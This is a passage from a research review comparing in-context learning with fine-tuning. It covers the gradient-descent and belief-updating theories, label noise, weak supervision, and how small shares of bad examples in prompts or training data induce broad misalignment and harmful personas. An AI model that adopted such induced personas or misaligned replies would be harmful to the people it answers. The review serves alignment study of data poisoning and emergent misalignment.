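*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) introduced this correspondence. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied a single layer of linear attention trained on many random regression problems. They proved that the weights with the lowest loss carry out exactly one gradient step, so training leads to gradient descent if it finds those weights. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer rescales the step to compensate. If the targets come from a nonlinear function, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues think this is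 because so simple a layer cannot exploit anything more complex. They also note that larger transformers trained on similar problems can learn ridge regression, which solves for the best weight directly, so gradient descent may be a result of the single layer's limits.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that in-context learning in GPT models is implicit fine-tuning. They rewrote attention in a form that mirrors a gradient update, and reported that prompted and fine-tuned models behave similarly on real language tasks. If this held in general, a prompt would act as a small training run without changing the model's weights.

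### Context as a temporary weight change

A newer result does not need linear attention. In a transformer, each attention layer feeds a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which begins by multiplying the attention output by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone, and a_D the output when the demonstrations D are also in the prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked for a change ΔW that would let the model do without the demonstrations, so that (W + ΔW)a = W a_D. The smallest such change is

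ΔW = W(a_D − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. To check the formula, we can multiply ΔW by a, which gives W(a_D − a) because aᵀa = ‖a‖². Adding Wa then gives W a_D. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, like a LoRA update of rank r = 1.

The identity is exact, and in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context differed from those with the altered weights by only about one millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position, every layer and the normalisation steps that practical transformers use. They also tested it only on regression and left language models to later work.

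Although the identity is exact, it may reveal little about learning, because it holds for any prompt, including one without demonstrations, and even for a model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive tokens of a prompt as successive steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be rewritten that way for some choice of loss. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same regression examples they had used in the prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning lowered the test loss in much the same way, and the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in nearly the same direction as those produced by fine-tuning. However, the model had been trained specifically to solve regression problems from its prompt.

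The obstacle to transfer is that the formula includes a, which depends on the query. A prompt full of reckless savings advice corresponds to one weight change when the question is about peanuts and another when it is about holidays, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all questions. Dherin and colleagues tried to find one fixed change that approximates a context's effect on every query. In a one-layer regression model, a change fitted to 100 queries worked nearly as well on new queries. Nobody has shown that a fixed change can do this for a language model across the range of questions its users ask.

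### Tests on pretrained language models

The regression results show that a transformer can carry out gradient descent, but not that a model pre-trained on text does so. This is the main objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023). The earlier studies either set the weights by hand or trained models only on the kind of problem they later tested. In a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, the hand-set version would need more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, and the real LLaMA has far fewer entries near zero. Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J, an open model, through part of its pre-training. Its ability to learn from a prompt hardly changed while its weights kept changing, so the ability does not seem to require one particular arrangement of weights.

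The order of the demonstrations provides a more direct test. Order affects a prompted model's output but not a gradient step on a whole batch, which sums over the examples. With eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied much more under ICL than under gradient descent. They also varied more under ICL than under stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent that are themselves sensitive to order.

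Shen and colleagues then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same one to eight demonstrations. The lists overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of epochs also had little overlap with one another, so low overlap cannot show that ICL is a different algorithm from gradient descent. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage with so few examples. Its accuracy on the news task was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

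*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, who had measured whether prompting and fine-tuning change the output of each attention layer in the same direction. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Deutch and colleagues show that one step in the calculation inflated the scores, so that even two random changes could reach 0.25. Without this step, the average score over six datasets was 0.10. Models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt, scored about as high as the trained model. On one sentiment dataset, they scored 0.09 and the trained model scored 0.05. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model scored clearly higher than the random models on some datasets and about the same or lower on others.

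Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference between in-context learning and gradient descent. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, but gradient descent also uses errors calculated from later layers to adjust each layer. They therefore tried a form of gradient descent that trains each layer separately on its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They do not rule out a looser correspondence.

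Results from more recent models are similar. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100 with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two classes. With the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per class, the prompted and fine-tuned models reached similar accuracy on new pairs but made different mistakes. The prompted model was more biased toward using the diagonal as the boundary, as though the task were to say which number is larger. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that was due next.

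The models' activations differed too. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had collapsed the inputs into two clusters, one for each label, while the prompted model kept more information about the individual numbers. LoRA weakened the collapse, but the activations still looked much more like those from full fine-tuning than those from ICL. Here the finding transfers in direction and roughly in size, but not in mechanism.

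### A prompt as evidence for a concept

The belief-updating theory makes no claim about how the model computes its answer. It treats a prompt as evidence about which of the concepts learned in pre-training applies. Let c be a concept such as "this speaker is a narcissist" and c′ its absence. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | D) / p(c′ | D) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(D | c) / p(D | c′)]

The left side is the odds of c after the demonstrations. The first ratio on the right is the odds before them, and the second measures how much better c explains the demonstrations than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so evidence adds up in log-odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −3 to about 5% and +3 to about 95%.

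Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this into a formula for a model's behaviour:

log-odds of c = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of demonstrations, all of which fit c. The constant b is the starting log-odds, which is negative for a persona that post-training has suppressed. The constant γ is the weight of the evidence, and α is a discount. If α were 0, every demonstration would count equally, but between 0 and 1 each one adds less than the one before. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is

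p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

This curve is S-shaped. The first demonstrations barely change the answers, the next few change them quickly, and later ones have little further effect.

The term am describes activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. To get the vector, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the activations on examples of the behaviour and subtracted the average on contrasting examples. The strength m says how much of it they add, and a converts that into log-odds. Steering shifts the starting point by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A positive m therefore moves the S-curve to the left, so that fewer demonstrations are enough, and a negative m moves it to the right. The two answers are equally likely when the log-odds reach zero, at

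N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 questions asking whether the model would make a certain statement, each answered yes or no to suit the persona. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities and at 0.97 with the tipping points N*. The formula also worked for a task in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences were swapped.

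The held-out data were other steering strengths on the same personas, so the high correlations show that the terms add up as predicted, but not that one persona's constants could be inferred from another's. The formula describes averages over many prompts, covers only two-way choices, and fails when the steering is very strong. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The theory may also cover only some tasks, since a model can only become more confident in a concept it already has. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as predicting the rolls of a die with an unknown bias. For tasks seen in training, the internal state was a weighted mixture of one vector per task, and the weights followed Bayes' rule closely. For new tasks, the state moved in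 directions almost at right angles to all of those vectors. Yan and colleagues also examined a language model in Bigelow and colleagues' persona setting and found that the mixture weights changed with the evidence much as Bayes' rule would predict. The theory should therefore fit personas and familiar traits better than invented grammars or new facts.

### Adding fine-tuning to the sum

Bigelow and colleagues did not study fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post about personas that models adopt after a few harmless biographical facts, proposed a third source of log-odds. Berczi and colleagues write the total as

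log-odds of c = prior + Δ_SFT + Δ_ICL

where Δ_SFT is the shift from fine-tuning and Δ_ICL the shift from the prompt. Training thus plays the same part as steering in the earlier formula: it moves the starting point from which the demonstrations work.

As an invented example, suppose the prior is −6, a probability of about 0.25%, and the prompt contributes 1.5√N (the formula above with γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5). Behaviour tips when 1.5√N = 6, at sixteen demonstrations. If light fine-tuning has already added 3, the prompt needs to contribute only 3, and the tipping point falls to four demonstrations.

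| Demonstrations in the prompt | Original model | After fine-tuning that adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 9 | 18% | 82% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 82% | 99% |

Fine-tuning alone produces the behaviour in 5% of answers, as do four demonstrations alone, but the two together produce it in 50%. Testing each separately would miss this large effect.

The sum is a proposal that has not been fully tested, and Berczi and colleagues list a joint fit of prompts and fine-tuning as future work. They did find that opposing demonstrations could undo much of a persona after light fine-tuning but little of it after heavier training, as one would expect if Δ_SFT grows with training. This is only mild support, because the formula has no rule for calculating Δ_SFT from the dataset, learning rate and number of epochs, so a researcher can choose whatever value fits the result. Wang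 and colleagues found that LoRA training on several tasks in effect added one fixed vector, which gives the proposal some independent support because steering also adds a fixed vector.

A proper test would measure the whole S-curve before and after fine-tuning. If the sum is right, training shifts the curve sideways, when plotted against N^(1−α), without changing its steepness. If training also changes γ, so that each demonstration has more or less effect than before, the two terms are not independent and the sum is wrong.

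### What the theories predict about transfer

If in-context learning were strictly equivalent to gradient descent, findings would transfer in direction, size and mechanism, but only to a matching amount of training. In the derivation above, one layer corresponds to one gradient step, so a prompt would stand in for light fine-tuning at best. The results on order already count against strict equivalence, as does the reversal curse, which affected fine-tuned models but not prompted ones.

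The theorem of Dherin and colleagues is consistent with the reversal curse only because it allows a different weight change for each question. The change for "Who directed the film?" can differ from the change for "What did she direct?". The theorem is therefore compatible with both transfer and its absence, and gives safety researchers no reason to expect either. It would become informative if one fixed weight change reproduced a prompt's effect across many unrelated questions in a real language model.

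Belief updating predicts only that findings about familiar personas should transfer in direction. If demonstrations are better evidence for a concept than against it, they should raise its log-odds both in a prompt and in training. The sizes of the increases can differ greatly, since the same dataset may raise the log-odds by 1 in a prompt and by 10 in training. This prediction assumes that Δ_SFT and Δ_ICL both reflect how well the concept explains the same data. The sum itself does not include that assumption, and without it the two terms could have opposite signs.

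An effect that appears in one regime at every dose and never in the other would refute the prediction, but it is hard to show that an effect never appears. If the weight of the evidence in the example were 0.1 instead of 1.5, the tipping point would be 3,600 demonstrations. Ninety demonstrations would raise the probability only from 0.25% to 0.64%, a change too small to detect in a hundred sampled answers. Berczi and colleagues report that three datasets known to change fine-tuned models had essentially no effect in prompts of up to ninety examples. The cause may be weak evidence or a real difference between the regimes. The model's log-probabilities could help distinguish these explanations, since on this theory they should start to move well before the answers do.

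The unnamed city in *Connecting the Dots* is harder for belief updating to explain. GPT-3.5 surely had a concept of each city, yet only fine-tuning activated it. A defender of belief updating can reply that the model failed to pick up the evidence in the prompt because it could not write out its reasoning. That is plausible, but if the same data can be strong evidence in training and almost none in a prompt, the theory no longer predicts transfer. Hidden-trait transmission, in which a model acquires another model's traits from its harmless-looking output, poses a similar problem because the text contains no obvious evidence for the trait.

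## How wrong labels affect each regime

Wrong labels contradict what a model learned in pre-training, so they show how far each regime can override that learning. They also matter in practice because people and models sometimes mislabel data, and the same faulty dataset may be used in a prompt or a training run. Researchers have measured the effect on both regimes with the same examples in small, older models, but the evidence for newer models and for harmful behaviour comes from separate experiments that are harder to compare.

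### Random errors, flipped labels and the sensitivity slope

Label noise, P, is the share of demonstrations whose label is wrong. If the noise is random and the task has L possible labels, each demonstration keeps its correct label with probability 1 − P and gets each of the wrong labels with probability P / (L − 1). Systematically flipped labels instead follow a rule, such as labeling every positive film review "negative" and every negative one "positive".

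In a task with two labels, raising P, the probability that a label is wrong, eventually reverses the rule. At P = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and at P = 1 they are all flipped. With six labels, P = 1 leaves five equally likely wrong answers for each input, so the demonstrations rule out one answer but don't consistently support another.

The usual summary of a model's sensitivity is a straight line fitted to its scores at several noise levels:

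accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · P

β₀ is the fitted accuracy with no errors, and β₁, the sensitivity, is the change as P goes from 0 to 1. If β₁ is −0.2, every additional 10% of wrong labels costs two percentage points. The slope has to be read together with β₀, because a model that learns nothing from its demonstrations has a slope of zero. The line can also hide a threshold. With plenty of data and two labels, an ideal learner that adopts whichever rule most labels support would stay at 100% until half of them were wrong and then drop to 0%.

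### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, used this slope to compare ICL with fine-tuning. They gave GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J (774 million to 6.7 billion parameters) the same sixteen demonstrations, either in a prompt or as training data. They tested six classification datasets at five noise levels from 0% to 100%, with five random samples of demonstrations, and searched for the best fine-tuning settings on each dataset. They scored the models by macro-F1, which balances precision and recall for each label, then averages across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

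The table shows the slope β₁ for each model. The all-task slopes are published, and the others come from fitting the same line to the paper's mean scores for each task type.

| Model | All tasks, ICL | All tasks, SFT | Two labels, ICL | Two labels, SFT | Three or more labels, ICL | Three or more labels, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | −0.094 | −0.174 | −0.140 | −0.058 | −0.048 | −0.291 |
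| GPT2-XL | −0.080 | −0.165 | −0.048 | −0.048 | −0.113 | −0.283 |
| GPT-J | −0.187 | −0.198 | −0.167 | −0.079 | −0.208 | −0.318 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ICL is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning. This holds on average, but the difference nearly disappears in GPT-J, the largest model, and comes entirely from the tasks with three or more labels. On the two-label tasks, ICL was at least as sensitive. Those tasks are weak evidence either way, because even with correct labels the models scored only 46 to 54, about the same as guessing.

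Even on the other tasks, GPT2-Large looks robust to wrong labels in context mainly because it learned so little there. With correct labels, it scored 21.9 in context and 42.6 after fine-tuning. GPT-J gives a fairer comparison because its two scores started close together, at 40.6 and 42.4. With a quarter of the labels wrong, it lost 4.6 points in context and 3.9 after fine-tuning. With half of them wrong, it lost 11.4 and 14.3, and with all of them wrong, 19.7 and 30.0. In-context learning was therefore more robust only at noise levels well above those of an ordinary dataset, and scores varied by more than ten points between samples of demonstrations. The finding that wrong labels do harm transfers between the two regimes, and for GPT-J the harm was also roughly equal in size at low noise.

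### Flipped labels and model size

GPT-J's steeper slope in context fits a pattern found in larger models at about the same time. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts that had sixteen demonstrations per label. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that adopted the reversed rule would fall below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but instruction-tuned versions, which were fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pre-training.

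Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute this division between small and large models. They filled the context windows of Llama and Falcon models with examples and looked at the models' probabilities as well as their final answers. Models of several sizes learned flipped labels to some extent, but they stayed less certain of them than of ordinary labels, and the gap stopped shrinking before the window was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once the prompt held many examples. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than ordinary ones, as one would expect if the difficulty comes from a conflict with pre-training.

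Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, the models tended to follow whichever rule had come last. For alignment, Kossen and colleagues infer from the two results that a prompt meant to make a model safe may fail to override its pre-training, and that later user input may override the prompt.

More recent work on small models is closer to Kossen and colleagues' view. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Across eight datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, it scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones.

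Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot make small models reverse their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate can only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. The accuracies show that after eight demonstrations the model is halfway between following the true labels and following the flipped ones, and that each extra demonstration moves it further from the true labels. Wei and colleagues used four times as many demonstrations on two-label tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text provided.

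### False rules in current models

Flipped-label tests usually treat following the demonstrations as an ability, but for safety it may be a failure. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,500 questions. For each question, the demonstrations all follow the same false rule, taken from or modelled on pseudo-science. The prompt hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, and the final question asks for the real answer. The score, called the Reality Rate, is the share of true answers among those that fit either reality or the false rule.

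GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 37% and 45%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.6%. Each prompt also states the false rule, so these scores reflect its effect as well as that of the flipped labels. Li and colleagues separated the two effects in the Qwen3 base models. Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by 29.8 points on average, removing the statement raised it by 7.5, and removing both raised it by 43.8. From the 0.6B to the 14B model, the Reality Rate slipped from 27.6% to 24.1%, even though accuracy on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

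Fine-tuning can change how a model treats wrong labels in its prompt. Symbol tuning trains a model on demonstrations whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it has to rely on the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that this restores the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had weakened. But Li and colleagues found that symbol tuning and a similar method reduced the share of true answers by up to 15 points. They then trained models on a mixture of prompts whose rule applied and prompts whose rule did not, which raised the share of true answers by 9.2% on average and also improved ordinary in-context learning.

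*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that training small transformers on regression problems with noisy answers made them more robust to heavy noise in their prompts. ICL's sensitivity to noise therefore depends a good deal on the model's earlier training, so a slope measured in GPT-J may not hold for a current assistant.

### Competing with pre-training and memorising errors

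The belief-updating theory gives a simple account of the prompted model. Suppose a model is choosing between the ordinary rule and the reversed one, and each demonstration adds γ to the log-odds of the rule it fits. With N demonstrations, a share P of them wrong, and a starting preference b for the ordinary rule,

log-odds of the ordinary rule = b + γN(1 − 2P)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting preference is b = 3, each demonstration has weight γ = 0.25, and there are N = 16 demonstrations. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the log-odds are 5 and the model follows the ordinary rule more than 99% of the time. With half of them wrong, the demonstrations cancel out and the starting preference alone gives 95%. With all of them flipped, the log-odds fall to −1 and the model follows the rule 27% of the time. Scattered errors thus do little harm to a model that already knows the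 task, while consistent errors can overturn its answers if there are enough of them. This account is too simple, because Kossen and colleagues found that later demonstrations count for more than earlier ones and that the effect levels off.

Fine-tuning responds differently because of its loss function. With cross-entropy, each example pushes the model toward its training label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, the push is 0.01 from a correctly labeled example and 0.99 from a wrongly labeled one. If 10% of the examples are wrong, their combined push is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from the correct ones. The errors dominate until the probability of the right label falls to 90%, the same as its share in the data, where the two pushes balance.

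The harm this does depends on how people use the model. If software always picks the most probable label, accuracy is unchanged, but if it samples, about one answer in ten is now wrong. An accuracy score based on the most probable label can therefore fail to reflect an effect of training that users would notice.

This balance assumes that the model cannot tell mislabelled inputs from the others. But over repeated epochs, it can learn the wrong label for each mislabelled input. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites earlier work showing that large networks can fit completely arbitrary labels, but can still generalise when wrong labels outnumber correct ones if they have more data. A set of sixteen with a quarter of the labels wrong has only four errors to memorise and twelve correct examples to counter them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such overfitting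 explains the steeper slopes of their fine-tuned models, but they did not measure whether the models had memorised the errors.

Newer fine-tuning results are mixed. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* cites a comparison across three model families in which wrong labels did more damage than bad grammar or typing errors. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) found that LoRA training on deliberately mislabelled Amazon reviews gave about the same results on other tasks as training on correct labels. But the model trained on correct labels reached only 48.7% on IMDB film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%, so there was little transfer for wrong labels to damage.

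### Labels from a weaker model

When a model becomes better at a task than the people or models that supervise it, its developers have to use labels from a weaker supervisor. The supervisor tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs, so its labels might teach the stronger model a false rule.

An experiment meant to repair noisy prompts also tests this. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller and older model than Llama2-7B, on a tenth of the correctly labeled data, then used it to label the ten demonstrations in each of Llama2-7B's prompts. They also tested Llama2-7B with correct labels and with random errors. The figures below are for prompts whose demonstrations resembled the question.

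| Task | BERT labels that were right | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with BERT's labels | Accuracy with a similar share of random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 81.9% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 69.1% (20% wrong) |
| Sentiment on a five-step scale | 49.6% | 49.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% (50% wrong) |

On paraphrases, the weaker model's mistakes did about as much harm as random ones. On sentiment, they did less harm, probably because many were close to the correct label, such as "good" instead of "great". The error rates match only approximately because the accuracy of BERT's labels depends on which demonstrations the prompts contained.

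Results were worse on the third task, detecting hate speech. Llama2-7B scored 57.4% with BERT's labels, 71.4% with correct labels, and 55.8% when half the labels were randomly wrong. Mistral-7B also scored about 57%, regardless of how Kang and colleagues chose the demonstrations. These similar scores suggest that BERT gave nearly every message the same label and that both models copied it. The harm from a weak supervisor thus depends more on whether its errors follow a simple rule than on how many it makes.

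This danger may be greater in training. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas a consistent mistake lowers the loss every time the model reproduces it. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* cites evidence that networks can still generalise when the errors favour easily confused labels, though they need more data. Its own experiments train models on simulated errors of this kind but do not test the same labels in a prompt, so it remains unclear whether a weak supervisor's mistakes do more harm in training than in context.

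Weak supervision can affect more than accuracy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that if supervisors cannot detect wrong solutions, training may reward them, and the model may then misbehave in other areas too.

### How many bad examples cause broad misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much of a dataset has to be bad to cause broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed either secure and insecure code or correct and subtly incorrect health advice. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Making 25% of the health advice incorrect was enough to produce broad misbehaviour, but the code had to be 75% insecure, and the effect was mild.

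The model's activations changed much sooner. The researchers had found a "toxic persona" feature that is active in misaligned models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. This feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Belief updating would predict such an early signal.

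*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment on GPT-4o with 6,000 examples, a single epoch, and 10% to 90% correct data about code, finance, health and law. The paper concludes that even 10% incorrect data makes a model dramatically less safe, but its results do not support this. Faulty code had no effect on moral alignment at any dose, and the other areas showed a noticeable effect only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect. The difference from OpenAI's 25% for health advice may be partly due to how the model chose its answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where the model gives its most probable answer, so a model with a 20% chance of a harmful reply may never give one.

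In their prompts, Afonin and colleagues mixed true and false answers to trivia questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. The false answers expressed mistaken beliefs and superstitions but gave no directly harmful advice. The lowest proportion of false answers, 12.5%, means two of sixteen demonstrations. The table gives the share of misaligned replies to 48 unrelated questions, each asked ten times.

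| False demonstrations out of 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned replies stayed below 2% with up to eight false answers, then rose fivefold between eight and twelve and tripled between twelve and sixteen. Most of the differences seen with few false answers are within the margin of error, because a single misaligned reply out of 480 adds 0.2 percentage points. Afonin and colleagues point out that even a rate that low could affect many people if a model has hundreds of millions of users.

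The dose curves for prompts and for training cannot be compared point by point. At a 25% share, the fine-tuning data contained 1,500 pieces of bad health advice, and the prompt contained four false answers to trivia questions. The models were different too, and OpenAI's grader was deliberately stricter than the one Afonin and colleagues based theirs on. In the prompts, the number and share of false answers rose together, so the curve does not show which one matters. The curves match only in their general direction. In both, a larger share of bad examples produces more misbehaviour, and a small share can leave few or no visible signs of it.

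## Format and content in the examples

A wrong label changes only one part of a demonstration. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "Review: The plot never gets going" and "Sentiment: negative". These lines show the model a layout, with the input after one heading and the answer after another. They also show one of the possible answers, the kind of text to expect, and roughly how long inputs and answers are. Finally, they pair this review with this answer, which is the mapping. If bad examples change a model's behaviour, any of these parts could be responsible, including ones the experimenter never meant to vary.

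### Random answers in a prompt

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with sixteen demonstrations in each prompt. When they replaced the answer in every demonstration with one drawn at random from the task's possible answers, scores fell by no more than five points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

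This is consistent with the finding that flipped labels can overturn a model's answers, because random labels on a two-label task are right half the time, so the right and wrong labels cancel out. Making all the labels wrong did more harm, at least in GPT-J, whose classification scores dropped by nearly 10%. Some losses from random labels were also much larger than the averages suggest. On one financial dataset, GPT-J's score fell by almost 14 points.

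Changing the other parts of the demonstrations usually lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. When they replaced the possible answers with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the answer from the input. Prompts with only inputs or only answers did about as well as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show what the inputs, answers and layout look like, while the mapping from inputs to answers comes from pre-training. They add that ICL may therefore fail on tasks whose mapping the model does not already have.

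All of these tasks had short answers from a fixed set. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with open-ended questions. They gave base models three demonstrations with long, polished answers and scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. These are the scores for the first turn.

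| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| The answers without the questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone were almost as useful as complete demonstrations, which supports the view that the model mostly picks up the answers' form. However, mismatched answers removed the whole benefit even when their style was right, and answers in the wrong style made the models much worse. Min and colleagues' result therefore does not extend to conversation, perhaps because a random label is still a possible answer to a classification question, whereas an answer about something else shows the model a pattern of ignoring the user.

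### Wrong examples in instruction tuning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, ran the closest fine-tuning counterpart. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on several hundred tasks and tested it on new ones. Each training input contained a description of the task, a solved example and a new question. In one version of the data, the solved example was wrong. With up to 50 training questions per task, the model trained on this version did almost as well as one trained with correct examples. With 200, the model trained with correct examples did slightly better.

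The parallel with random labels in prompts is loose. The wrong answers were part of the training input, but the target answers were still correct. The experiment shows that the model learned to do without the example, but it doesn't show that the model can learn a task from wrong answers. In the GPT-J comparison above, using wrong answers as training targets did harm.

Kung and Peng also put wrong examples in the prompt at test time, which lowered the scores of all their fine-tuned models. The losses came mainly from analogy tasks, where the example is the best evidence of which relation the model should complete. So the mapping from inputs to outputs matters in a prompt when the model cannot infer it from the rest of the input.

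The most useful control was a program that guesses at random among the permitted answers. Before fine-tuning, T5 gave the exact right answer to 12.8% of classification questions, and only 27% of its replies were permitted answers. Training on a single question per task raised these figures to 43% and 97%. The random guesser scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 questions per task, accuracy rose to 52%, which random guessing cannot explain.

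In both in-context learning and fine-tuning, a small amount of data mainly teaches a model the form of an answer. A safety study that adapts a model on a few examples and then asks it yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions needs to control for this, because a model that has only started answering in a valid format can appear to have changed its views.

### Wrong steps and broken reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting adds a worked solution to each demonstration, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) replaced these solutions with invalid ones. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the question is how many are left after they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister had 10 more than Leah,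 adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did a similar study with fine-tuning in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long maths solutions written by a reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the data. The table compares the two studies. The prompting scores are for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the fine-tuning scores are averages over four harder maths benchmarks.

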